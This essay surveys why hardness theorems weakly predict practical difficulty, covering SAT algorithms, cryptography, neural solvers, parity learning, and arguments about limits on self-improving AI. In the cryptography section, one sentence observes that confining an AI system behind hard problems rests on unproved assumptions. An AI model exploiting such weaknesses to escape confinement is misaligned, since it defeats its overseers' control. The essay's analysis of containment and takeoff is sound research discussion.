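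*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm becomes faster than the best existing methods. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, the crossover was at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses, and Majdoddin's improvements lowered it to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the estimated crossover with his improvements is still 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables.

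The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every two nodes share a string of bits that must match at both ends. It then replaces the tests for a match with a sum of positive and negative terms that are each easier to calculate, merges groups of nodes, and starts again on the smaller network. Each round divides the exponent by about √2 but squares the number of nodes needed at the start. Halving the exponent takes two rounds, so it raises the required number of nodes to the fourth power. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm built on the same plan, however well tuned, can beat existing methods on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

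Practical programs for satisfiability had long since stopped depending on the worst case. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, sets variables one at a time and derives the values each choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that excludes the combination responsible, so the search never tries it again. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the ETH-refuting algorithm will ever beat this method.

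The conjectures proved fragile here, while the practical difficulty stayed about the same. For protein structure, the hardness theorems stood, but the practical difficulty largely disappeared. These cases suggest that whether a hardness assumption is true is weak evidence about whether people can solve the problem in practice, and vice versa.

### Cryptography

In cryptography the two questions are much more closely related, because cryptographers want practical difficulty and build it from problems they believe to be hard. Worst-case hardness isn't enough for them. A bank chooses its keys at random, so nearly every key has to be safe, and a problem that is hard on only a few inputs would be useless. The proteins that natural selection produced are easier to fold than the worst case, but cryptographers choose their own distribution of instances to be hard. A proof that P and NP differ would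 not guarantee their success, since it would concern only the worst case.

Learned approximation doesn't help against a well-designed cipher, because a nearly right key is useless. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the decrypted message in no recognisable pattern, so a key with 127 correct bits produces gibberish, just as a random key does. An attacker who knew that exactly one bit was wrong could correct it within 128 attempts, but there is no way to tell from the gibberish that the key is close.

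A network learning to play Go or predict protein shapes improves through many small corrections, and each slightly better answer earns a slightly better score. Guessing encryption keys offers no such gradual improvement. More data wouldn't help, since an attacker can already generate as many pairs of keys and encrypted messages as a computer can store. Fortnow asks what a fast method for all NP problems would let people do that they can't already do by other means, and he names only code-breaking.

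All this assumes that the cipher has no hidden mathematical weakness. Finding one requires exact reasoning, at which AI systems had become very good by late 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in part of the cryptography that internet security depends on. Each company made its discovery independently. Because the weaknesses are mathematical, they were there long before any model found them.

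The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and the statement doesn't name the affected algorithms. It describes the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

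The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US notices from 2 December that described the danger differently. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, while in the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information.

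Outsiders can't yet tell how much the findings matter at the key sizes people use. A weakness can be real but harmless in practice, like the n^1.9992 algorithm for 3SUM. The companies' haste suggests that this weakness is not harmless, or that they expect someone to build on it soon. If so, the cryptographic problem, unlike 3SUM, became easier in practice when the hardness assumption failed.

The replacement standards also rest on unproved assumptions. According to the joint statement, cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", which is also why people trusted the 3SUM hypothesis. Decades of failed human attempts to refute an assumption are weaker evidence for it than they used to be, because AI models have now refuted several assumptions that had survived such attempts. Failed attempts by the strongest models would be better evidence, but only until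 stronger models exist. The same limit applies to proposals to confine an AI system behind hard problems.

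## Why do learned approximations beat some hard problems and not others?

A hardness proof concerns the most difficult input of each size, while a learned model only has to do well on the inputs it receives. Machines can therefore succeed at Go or protein structure prediction without contradicting any theorem, but this doesn't guarantee success. On several standard hard problems, neural networks have done worse than conventional programs a few lines long. The usual way of training a network also almost always misses some patterns that a computer can find in under a millisecond.

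### A maximum and an average

Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, define a program's worst-case complexity as

max T(x),

where T(x) is the time it takes on input x and the maximum is over all inputs of a given size. Average-case complexity is

E[T(x)],

the expected time when x comes from a stated distribution. Suppose a program takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. Its worst case is exponential. But if all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the exception adds only 2ⁿ/2ⁿ = 1 step to the average. A proof that every program needs exponential time on some input would be true of this one, and no guide to how long its users wait.

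A trained network takes about the same time on every input of a given size, so it fails by giving wrong answers, not by running too long. Let err(x) be 1 if its answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. If P and NP differ, any fast program for an NP-hard problem gets infinitely many inputs wrong. Its users care about

E[err(x)] = Σ D(x) err(x),

where D(x) is the probability of meeting input x. A wrong answer to an input that never occurs adds nothing to this sum. Even with all inputs equally likely, a network could be wrong on 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰ possible 100-bit inputs and still make only one mistake in a million.

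Defining "efficient on average" took some care because a program's average running time can depend heavily on the type of computer. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) point out in *Average-Case Complexity* that if a slower type of computer squares every running time, the program above takes 2²ⁿ steps on its one bad input, and its average becomes about 2ⁿ. Leonid Levin's 1986 definition avoids this problem by allowing very slow inputs as long as they are correspondingly rare. A program counts as efficient on average if, for some positive constant c, the probability that it takes more than T steps is at most a polynomial in n divided by Tᶜ.

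Levin also showed that if one particular problem is easy on average, so is every problem in NP, for every distribution that an efficient process can generate. But that problem is somewhat artificial, and Bogdanov and Trevisan write that nobody had found the right way to apply the theory to natural problems. They also call it a major open question whether P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average for such a distribution. So the theory makes the question precise, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether the inputs in a particular database are easy.

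### Work done in advance

Training also shifts some of the computation to before the input arrives. Complexity theorists use the term advice string for information that a program receives in advance and that depends only on the input's size. For example, one standard test for prime numbers uses randomly chosen helper numbers and occasionally makes a mistake, but using the first 12 primes as helpers gives the correct answer for every number below 2⁶⁴. This had to be established only once, and now everyone can use a fast test that makes no mistakes in that range. A network's trained weights are advice in this sense, but they don't guarantee a correct answer.

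Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if advice of polynomial length made NP-complete problems easy on every input, a hierarchy of apparently harder problem classes would collapse, which few researchers expect. Trained weights are a form of advice, so training alone is unlikely to make the worst cases easy. It helps most when the inputs that occur share patterns that a limited number of weights can capture, and when an approximate answer is still useful.

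### Bad inputs that vanish with a little noise

The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, was the standard example of an algorithm that works much better than its worst case. It solves linear programming problems like those in the travelling salesman proofs. The allowed solutions form a many-sided solid, and the method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution at each step. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. Yet for almost every major rule for choosing the next corner, someone has constructed a problem that takes exponentially many steps.

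In the 1970s and 1980s, several mathematicians proved that the method is fast on random problems. This was only a partial explanation, because real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng therefore combined the maximum with the average:

max E[T(x + σ‖x‖g)].

In smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst input x, and then random noise g, scaled by σ and by the size ‖x‖ of the input, alters every number in it. If σ is zero, this is the worst case, and if σ is very large, the noise swamps the input and leaves the average case. Spielman and Teng's short article *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* compares this to blurring a graph of running times and measuring the highest remaining peak. They proved that for one version of the simplex method this peak is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, so the inputs that make the method slow are narrow spikes in the graph.

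Their first bound was far too high to explain the method's speed. For 10 variables, 100 constraints and σ = 0.01, it allows about 10²⁸⁷ steps, ignoring constant factors. The solid has at most 1.7 × 10¹³ corners, so visiting every corner would take fewer steps than the bound allows. Bach and Huiberts proved a bound of about 10⁵ steps for the same problem and showed that its dependence on σ is close to the best possible.

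Noise makes only some NP-hard problems easy. *Smoothed Analysis of the Art Gallery Problem* (2018) cites a theorem that a problem with yes/no choices becomes easy exactly when a program can solve it in time polynomial in the numbers themselves, rather than in their number of digits. This includes packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. It excludes the travelling salesman problem, unless P equals NP, because that problem is NP-hard even if every distance is 1 or 2. So noisy data can't be the general reason that William Cook's group could solve such large instances.

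### Why do satisfiability solvers work?

Satisfiability solvers also perform better in practice than theory would suggest. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) recounts how they got faster by orders of magnitude around 2000. The standard method, conflict-driven clause learning, returns exact answers. It learns by recording combinations of values to avoid, not by fitting a model to data, so its success must come largely from the formulas people give it.

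*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that modern solvers handle many very large industrial formulas but fail on most random formulas, even smaller ones. Malik and Zhang (2009) attribute this success to practical formulas not being adversarial. That must be part of the answer, but it doesn't identify what the easy formulas have in common. A popular candidate is community structure, in which the variables fall into groups and share most of their conditions with others in the same group. A formula describing a computer chip might have one such group for each component.

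Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard on formulas with strong community structure, so that structure alone can't be enough to make formulas easy. For example, if you add thousands of easy, unconnected formulas to a hard one, the result splits neatly into groups but is as hard as before. They also proved that the standard method takes exponential time on some random formulas designed to imitate industrial ones. *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021) proposes a richer measure, with groups nested inside groups, but presents it as an intermediate goal and not a full explanation. In 2014 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi wrote that "we have no understanding" of why the solvers' particular rules of thumb work so well.

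This weakens the general account. Real instances probably do have structure, but unless someone can measure it beforehand, citing it only restates that the solver worked.

Machines can improve the solvers without such a theory. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents improve an exact method instead of training a network to guess its answers. The agents rewrote whole solver programs over 70 rounds, with only problems from the 2024 solver competition as tests. On the 2025 problems, the best of these programs solved 347 within the time limit, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same hardware.

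### Where neural networks lost to simple programs

Finding the largest independent set in a network, meaning the largest group of points with no links between them, is NP-hard. In 2022 Martin Schuetz and colleagues at Amazon reported that a graph neural network, which passes information along the links, matched or beat existing solvers on this and a related problem. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared it with a simple greedy program that repeatedly takes the point with the fewest links and deletes its neighbours. On random networks with five links per point, the greedy program's sets were 6% larger. With a million points, it was more than 10,000 times faster.

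In a reply, Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) objected that greedy methods are bound to do well on such sparse networks. They also changed the type of graph network and one setting. The new version matched the greedy program at three links per point, reaching 94.7% of a theoretical upper bound, and was slightly behind at five. This shows that graph networks do not always lose to greedy methods. But Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had also listed simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it goes on. It reaches 98.4% of the bound at three links.

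Schuetz and colleagues expected neural networks to do better on denser problems. In *Unrealized Expectations*, Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025) tested several newer methods and found that they generally fell further behind conventional solvers as density increased. On random networks with 3,000 points and an average of 100 links each, the conventional solver KaMIS found sets of 201.5 points on average, using a single processor thread. The best trained model found 194.1 and the greedy program 183.6. One of the trained models made nearly the same choices as the greedy program.

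On an NP-hard problem, the best trained model was within 4% of KaMIS, which is a better approximation method, so these results don't show that the hardness theorem's exponential worst case held the model back. People often use evidence about whether learning beats the best conventional method to answer the separate question of whether it gets around a worst-case bound, or the reverse.

Neural solvers also do worse on problems that differ from their training problems. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested one whose travelling salesman tours were only 0.72% worse than the best on a standard benchmark. The gap was 10% on older competition problems and 77% on a harder set. The 77% figure counts a missing answer as a gap of 100%, and the solver returned nothing within an hour for ten million cities. Training did cut the gap of a simple tour-improvement procedure from 20% to 4%,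 but Keld Helsgaun's conventional program had a gap of 0.03%.

In another test, a network had to choose extra junctions for the cheapest tree connecting a set of points. It learned quickly when the costs were distances on a plane and made no progress when they weren't. This suggests that such networks rely on nearby points being related. Language models that wrote ordinary algorithms sometimes did better, and one beat the leading human-designed program on a hard set of delivery-routing problems. But their results varied a lot from problem to problem.

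Random satisfiability comes closer to a real barrier. When each condition involves four variables, large random formulas almost always have a solution below 9.931 conditions per variable and almost never above it. Shortly below that threshold, the solutions split into many separate clusters, and programs that make small changes tend to get stuck between them. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) estimated where each method breaks down on very large formulas. The better of two neural solvers reached 9.1 conditions per variable. A conventional search, which picks a random broken condition and considers changing one of its variables, reached 9.8. Every method tested broke down below the threshold. With three variables per condition, which most earlier studies had used, the neural solver came close to the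 search, reaching 4.1 against 4.2.

The planted clique problem is to find a group of points that somebody has hidden in a random network by linking them all to each other. Suppose the network has a million points and every other pair has a 50% chance of being linked. Fully linked groups that arise by chance have fewer than 40 members, so an exhaustive search could identify a hidden group of 100, but the standard fast methods only work if the hidden group has about 600 members or more. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi report that a neural network designed for such problems did worse than two conventional methods. A result from one neural network is weak evidence about what learning could do here.

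Published successes can also mislead. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve equations from fluid dynamics and related fields faster or better with machine learning. They judged that 60 had used a weak comparison. The most common fault was to time a rough neural solver against a highly accurate conventional one, which would also run much faster on a coarser grid. They re-ran ten of the comparisons fairly, and the conventional method did better in seven. Of two networks claimed to be a thousand times faster than the conventional method, one was ten times slower and the other was seven times faster.

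McGreivy and Hakim excluded weather and climate from their review, so it doesn't undermine the forecasting results, which compared neural networks with the models that weather services use. They recommend CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction, as an example for other fields because it leaves researchers little freedom to choose comparisons that favor their own methods.

### Parity: easy to compute, hard to learn

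Suppose someone secretly chooses some of the positions in a 50-bit string. The answer for any string is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. You see random strings with their answers and have to find the rule. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible rules.

Networks learn by gradient descent, but here the direction that reduces the error contains almost no information. A guess with 49 of the 50 positions right agrees with the true rule on exactly half of all strings, which is no better than tossing a coin. To see how weak the signal is, write the answers as +1 and −1, and let f be the network's output, y the correct answer and w one weight. The slope of the average squared error (halved for convenience) is

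E[f ∂f/∂w] − E[y ∂f/∂w].

Only the second term depends on the secret. The 2⁵⁰ possible rules are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of this term across all the rules sum to E[(∂f/∂w)²]. For a typical rule, the term is therefore about 2⁻²⁵, or one 30-millionth, the size of ∂f/∂w. Detecting it among the random differences between examples takes around 10¹⁵ examples. Rules that use only two or three positions are much easier to learn, because there are only about 21,000 of them.

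Linear algebra finds any of the rules quickly. With three positions, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for the chosen positions and 0 for the others. If the string 110 has the answer 1, then s₁ + s₂ must be odd. If 011 also has the answer 1, then s₂ + s₃ is odd, and if 010 has the answer 0, then s₂ = 0. So s₁ and s₃ are both 1, and the secret positions are the first and the third. With 50 positions, 60 random examples determine the rule more than 99.9% of the time, and solving the equations takes about 150,000 simple steps.

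The number of candidate rules is the same for gradient descent and linear algebra, so it can't explain why only linear algebra succeeds. A rule that is easy to compute can still be hard to learn. A small network can represent this rule perfectly, but gradient descent has no practical way to find the weights. This limit applies to training a network to find the rule. A language model that recognises the puzzle can write the linear algebra program instead.

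Noise makes the problem harder for linear algebra too. If 10% of the answers are wrong, a batch of 50 examples is free of errors about once in 200 tries, so a program can still succeed by trying many batches. With 1,000 positions, a batch needs 1,000 examples, and the chance that it is free of errors falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Better methods exist, but cryptographers have built ciphers on the assumption that none is fast enough to break them.

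Extra data can also replace computation. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) constructed a learning problem whose examples reveal a satisfiability formula together with pieces of its encoded solution. After a few useful examples, a learner knows the formula but still has to solve it, whereas with enough examples it can read off the solution. Under an assumption close to P ≠ NP, they proved that no fast method can succeed with only a few examples. The related sequences that AlphaFold 2 uses play much the same role as the extra examples.

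### Can machines learn every pattern in nature?

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has conjectured that classical (non-quantum) computers can efficiently learn any pattern found in nature. Walczak's *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* quotes him suggesting on a podcast that maybe everything in the universe is "computationally tractable, if you look at it in the right way". Hassabis gave protein folding as an example of going beyond what P versus NP had led people to expect.

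There is a good argument that learned approximations can succeed on some problems that are hard in the worst case, such as protein folding. Nature doesn't solve the worst cases, so a model of nature doesn't have to.

But a process can be easy to run and hard to learn. Cryptography depends on one-way functions, which a computer can calculate quickly but can't efficiently reverse on random inputs. If such functions exist, an efficient physical process can produce data whose pattern no efficient program can recover. This would refute the conjecture only if a laptop running a cipher counts as part of nature. Excluding the laptop seems reasonable, since nobody designed rivers or proteins to conceal how they work, but then the conjecture needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't simply mean "learnable".

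Quantum systems are a more direct problem for the conjecture. Hassabis acknowledged that colleagues in quantum computing would say there are limits. Some quantum processes run quickly in a laboratory, yet every known classical method for predicting them in general takes exponential time. Neural networks have done well on particular molecules, which is encouraging but doesn't settle the general case. Weather is less of a problem. A network can learn how the atmosphere behaves and still be unable to predict the weather on a given day next month, because the starting measurements don't contain the necessary information.

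Walczak's own objection is that AlphaGo could test its surprising moves by simulating games, but nobody can simulate whether an audience will laugh or a line of research will prove useful in 20 years. He also argues that training discourages novelty, an argument that looks much less convincing now that AI has produced new ideas in mathematics. Mathematical ideas can be checked easily and reliably, however, so these results don't refute his point that human affairs lack such a check.

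The conjecture is difficult to refute as it stands, because if a network fails, the conjecture's defenders can ask for more data or call the pattern unnatural. A proper test would specify the physical process, the amount of data and the computing budget in advance.

### What to check beforehand

The successes and failures suggest four conditions, each of which someone can examine before training a model.

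| Condition | A check to make first | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs that occur have structure | See whether simple methods do better on real inputs than on random ones of the same size | Random satisfiability near its threshold |
| Near misses are useful | Alter a correct answer slightly and score it | Parity, encryption keys |
| Data are plentiful, or checking an answer is cheap | Count the independent examples, or time the checker | Proposed materials that a laboratory has to make and test |
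| The link from input to answer is stable | Hold back the largest, newest or strangest cases and test on those | Neural solvers on much larger tours |

A problem doesn't have to meet all four conditions. A mathematical proof has to be exactly right, but checking one takes little computation. If 1% of a model's attempts are correct and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will include a correct one more than 99% of the time. Repeated guessing doesn't work for encryption keys, because each guess has almost no chance of being right.

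The conditions concern whether a learned model will work, but whether it is worth using also depends on how good conventional methods already are. Conventional approximations were excellent for independent sets and poor for protein structure, so a model that learned equally well on both would have looked far more impressive on proteins. The table also draws on cases whose outcomes were already known, so its good fit to them is weak evidence. A stronger test would be to record its predictions for new problems before anyone tries machine learning on them.

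## Can complexity theory rule out general or self-improving AI?

A limit on one task, such as forecasting the weather, doesn't limit what AI can do elsewhere. Some writers have used complexity theory to argue for limits on AI in general, claiming that machines can't learn human-like intelligence from examples, that an AI which redesigns itself will soon stop improving, and that hard problems limit any mind, however intelligent. Complexity theory gives good reason to think that no AI will be able to solve everything, but none of these arguments shows that AI must stop near the human level.

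### Training a three-node network

In the late 1980s many researchers trained neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributes to the network's error. The method was very slow, and Blum and Rivest asked in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* whether a much better one could exist.

They considered about the smallest network worth training. It has n inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. An output unit does the same with the outputs of the two hidden units. The training problem is to decide whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes the network produce the correct output for every example in a given list.

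Blum and Rivest proved this NP-complete by translating another NP-complete problem, set splitting, into it. Suppose there are three items, a, b and c, and two groups, {a, b} and {b, c}. The task is to divide the items between two teams so that neither group is entirely on one team. Putting a and c on one team and b on the other works. With thousands of items and groups, no known method is fast in every case.

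Each item becomes a training example with a single 1: 100 for a, 010 for b and 001 for c. The network should answer no to these. Each group becomes an example with a 1 for every member, which gives 110 and 011, and the network should answer yes to these and to 000. Six further examples, on three additional inputs, force the network to answer yes only when both hidden units do. Each hidden unit can then represent a team and reject the items on it. Here the first unit can answer no when

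−x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ < −½,

which rejects a and c, and the second when

3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ < −½,

which rejects b. Neither unit rejects 110 or 011, because the totals for those are all 2.

Any weights that fit the examples also give a valid division. If a unit accepts 000 but rejects both 100 and 010, the weights on a and b are each negative enough to fall below the threshold. Their sum is then below it too, so the unit rejects 110 and the network misclassifies it. A correct network therefore never puts a whole group on one team, and a fast program for training the network would also solve set splitting quickly.

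Blum and Rivest expected methods like backpropagation to run slowly in general, but they did not predict that neural networks would fail. They noted that a training problem that is hard for one network might be easy for another, or with a different encoding of the inputs. In their example, a network's output unit outputs 1 when exactly one of its two hidden units does. Training this network is NP-complete if the inputs can take three values. But a single unit can do the same job if it also receives the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming can train that unit in polynomial time. This works because the two hidden units give different outputs when their totals, measured from their thresholds, have opposite signs, which makes the product of the totals negative. That product expands to a weighted sum of the inputs and their pairwise products. For 100 inputs there are about 5,000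 pairs, which a computer can easily handle.

Engineers later relied on the same freedom to choose the network. The difficulty in the proof comes largely from fitting a set of examples with only two hidden units. With one hidden unit for every yes example, no search is needed, because it is easy to set a unit to accept one input and reject all others. Such a network would fit its examples by memorising them, without learning anything.

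Extra units don't fully explain why training works, though. Blum and Rivest proved the same hardness for networks with n² hidden units that must all agree, since the examples can outnumber the units. Accepting some errors isn't a full explanation either, because Stephen Judd had already shown that for some networks it is NP-complete to get even two-thirds of the examples right. Researchers later proved a similar theorem for one kind of continuous unit, so smoother units don't remove the problem. The remaining explanation is that photographs and sentences are very unlike disguised set-splitting puzzles. They surely are, but as with satisfiability solvers, nobody can yet state exactly which property of real data makes training work.

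### Can machines learn human behaviour from examples?

In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published a theorem with a much broader conclusion in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. The theorem is about whether anyone could produce a thinking machine by learning from human data. They don't object to thinking machines in principle, since they consider it useful to think of human cognition as a form of computation.

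They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour on demand. Each example pairs a situation s with what a person did in it. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε.

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that would be human-like in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random. If 3 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, Ingenia's program only has to succeed slightly more than 0.3% of the time. The margin ε can shrink as situations get longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some polynomial, such as 1/n³. Ingenia only has to find such a program with a similarly small probability. The reasoning is that if the task is intractable even on these generous terms, real engineers cannot do it either.

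The proof uses a problem that complexity theorists already consider intractable. You can draw strings of n bits, each labelled yes or no, and must determine whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss. Now suppose a fast learning method could meet Ingenia's target for any source of examples. You could give it the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, then test the program it found on new strings. If the program reliably beat a coin toss, you would know the first case held, and if repeated attempts failed, you would know it was the second. The learning method would have solved the intractable problem, so no such method exists.

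*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) located the error in the words "any source of examples". The informal argument is about examples that come from people, but the proof lets them come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including one designed to hide its pattern. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such source, which researchers had known in general terms since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

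The same proof would also rule out learning tasks that machines can already learn. Guerzhoy points out that you could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without changing any of the mathematics. Neural networks learned to classify those photographs well in 2012. You could even substitute the task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a program can learn almost at once.

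Guerzhoy also considers a possible repair to the proof. People can carry out algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour might be as unlearnable as a cipher. He replies that people usually do this with pen and paper, and if their working is in the data, the rule may become easy to learn. If the working and the secret key are removed from the data, the rest is unlearnable, but no sensible person would expect a machine to learn it. Most of the complicated algorithms that people carry out also already exist as computer code, which a machine could learn from directly.

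Defenders of the theorem stress that people can handle an unbounded range of situations, from simple to complex, but this doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn. Addition also applies to an unlimited range of inputs, and its rule fits on one page. To repair the proof, somebody would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that this is feasible, but doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is easy to learn.

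Language models are awkward evidence for van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem covers even systems that match human behaviour only slightly better than chance. If the text so far is the situation and the next word is the behaviour, a model choosing among 100,000 words does far better than chance at picking one that a person might write. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations get longer without limit, but for the same reason the theorem doesn't limit systems of any particular size. Some important part of human thinking may still be too hard to learn from examples, but this would need separate evidence.

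### Naam's arithmetic

The technologist Ramez Naam fully believed that people could build an intelligent machine, but he doubted that it could improve itself very far. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), he wrote that most interesting problems get disproportionately harder as they get larger. In the version quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he wrote that if the work of designing intelligence grew as N², as it does for the fastest methods in computational chemistry, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could only design a new one 70% as intelligent as itself.

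This is a slip in arithmetic. Call the team's ability 1, and suppose it can design an AI of ability 2 in a year. If the work grows as the square of the ability, a builder of ability B can design, in a year, an AI of ability

N = 2√B.

The team has ability B = 1 and builds an AI with intelligence N = 2, as assumed. That AI has B = 2, so it can build one with N = 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than itself. Naam had divided by √2 (1/1.41 = 0.71) when he should have multiplied. As Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the 70% figure could never have been right, because an AI can always copy itself and get a successor that is 100% as intelligent.

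Naam has since corrected the post, which now gives a gain of about 40% for the first redesign and 19% for the next, with the total "topping out at an overall doubling". This matches the formula, which gives abilities of 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on toward 4. But the correction weakens the conclusion. The process now stops at an AI four times as capable as the entire team that started it, which would be a momentous result even with no further improvement. Branwen makes a similar point about I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who developed the idea of runaway machine intelligence. Neither required the growth to be endless, only that it end somewhere above the human level.

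The ceiling of 4 doesn't follow from the square law alone. It also depends on giving every AI the same single year and making it start the design from scratch. Given four years, the AI of ability 4 could design one of ability 8. And real researchers keep what their predecessors learned. Suppose that reaching ability N takes Nᵖ units of work in total, that earlier work still counts, and that an AI's rate of work is proportional to its ability. Then each doubling of ability takes

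2ᵖ⁻¹

times as long as the one before. With Naam's square law, p is 2 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Growth slows in percentage terms but never reaches a ceiling. With p = 1, doublings come at a steady pace. With p = 0.5, each takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress would run away until something else stopped it, such as a shortage of electricity.

So Naam was right that a rapid takeoff needs difficulty to grow no faster than about linearly, at least if the amount of computing stays the same. But complexity theory doesn't give the value of p, because "designing intelligence" isn't a formal problem with an input size. He borrowed the exponent 2 from chemistry, where it describes how the work of a simulation grows with the number of atoms, and there is no particular reason to expect the same exponent for designing intelligence.

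Naam's other evidence was Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and a huge number of processors to design better processors. Those processors then help design the next ones. This has not led to a takeoff, and Naam notes that each doubling took roughly the same time. That is a fair objection to the view that every feedback loop runs away, but it doesn't show that progress will stall, because decades of steady doubling is exponential growth. Intel is also an imperfect comparison for self-improving AI, since it kept investing more to maintain that pace and couldn't copy its best engineers.

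### Branwen's reply, premise by premise

Branwen fills in the steps that arguments like Naam's leave out. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small instances of them. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals. Solving these brings only slightly larger rewards, which have only small consequences in the long run. The conclusion depends on every one of these steps.

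The success of conventional programs on travelling salesman problems already answers the claim about NP-hard tasks. Branwen also disputes the claim that the best agent's lead would be slight, arguing that complexity theory deliberately ignores the constant factors that separate a fast machine from a slow one, and that a capable agent can obtain more hardware. How much extra computation helps depends on how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, n. If the work grows as n², a million times more computation solves problems 1,000 times larger. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same increase adds only about 20 to n. So on tasks that actually take exponential work, the best agent's lead would be slight, as the argument requires.

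Branwen's reply about rewards is better. In competitive settings, a slight lead can decide the outcome. He calculates that a chess program expected to take 94% of the points from Magnus Carlsen in single games would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A shipping company that removed the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes would have a major advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in that business are only a few per cent. Branwen also notes that a cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Each added neuron surely contributed less than the one before, but people still remade the planet. The comparison is only suggestive, since elephants have three times as many neurons as people do.

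The most robust part of the reply holds even if AI is never better than people at anything. Training a champion Go player takes more than 15 years, but anyone with a trained program can copy it in minutes. Millions of copies of a human-level AI could change society a great deal without solving larger problems than a person can.

These objections defeat the claim that computational difficulty makes AI unimportant, but they don't show that self-improvement will speed up. Branwen argues that small advantages compound, which happens only if the next improvement isn't so much harder that it cancels the gain. That depends on the exponent p, which has to be measured.

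### What the 2026 data show

The best public data come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (late 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. OpenAI measured every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training.

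In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The speed-up is surprising because loss usually falls more slowly as models improve, with each further reduction taking a larger multiple of the computing power.

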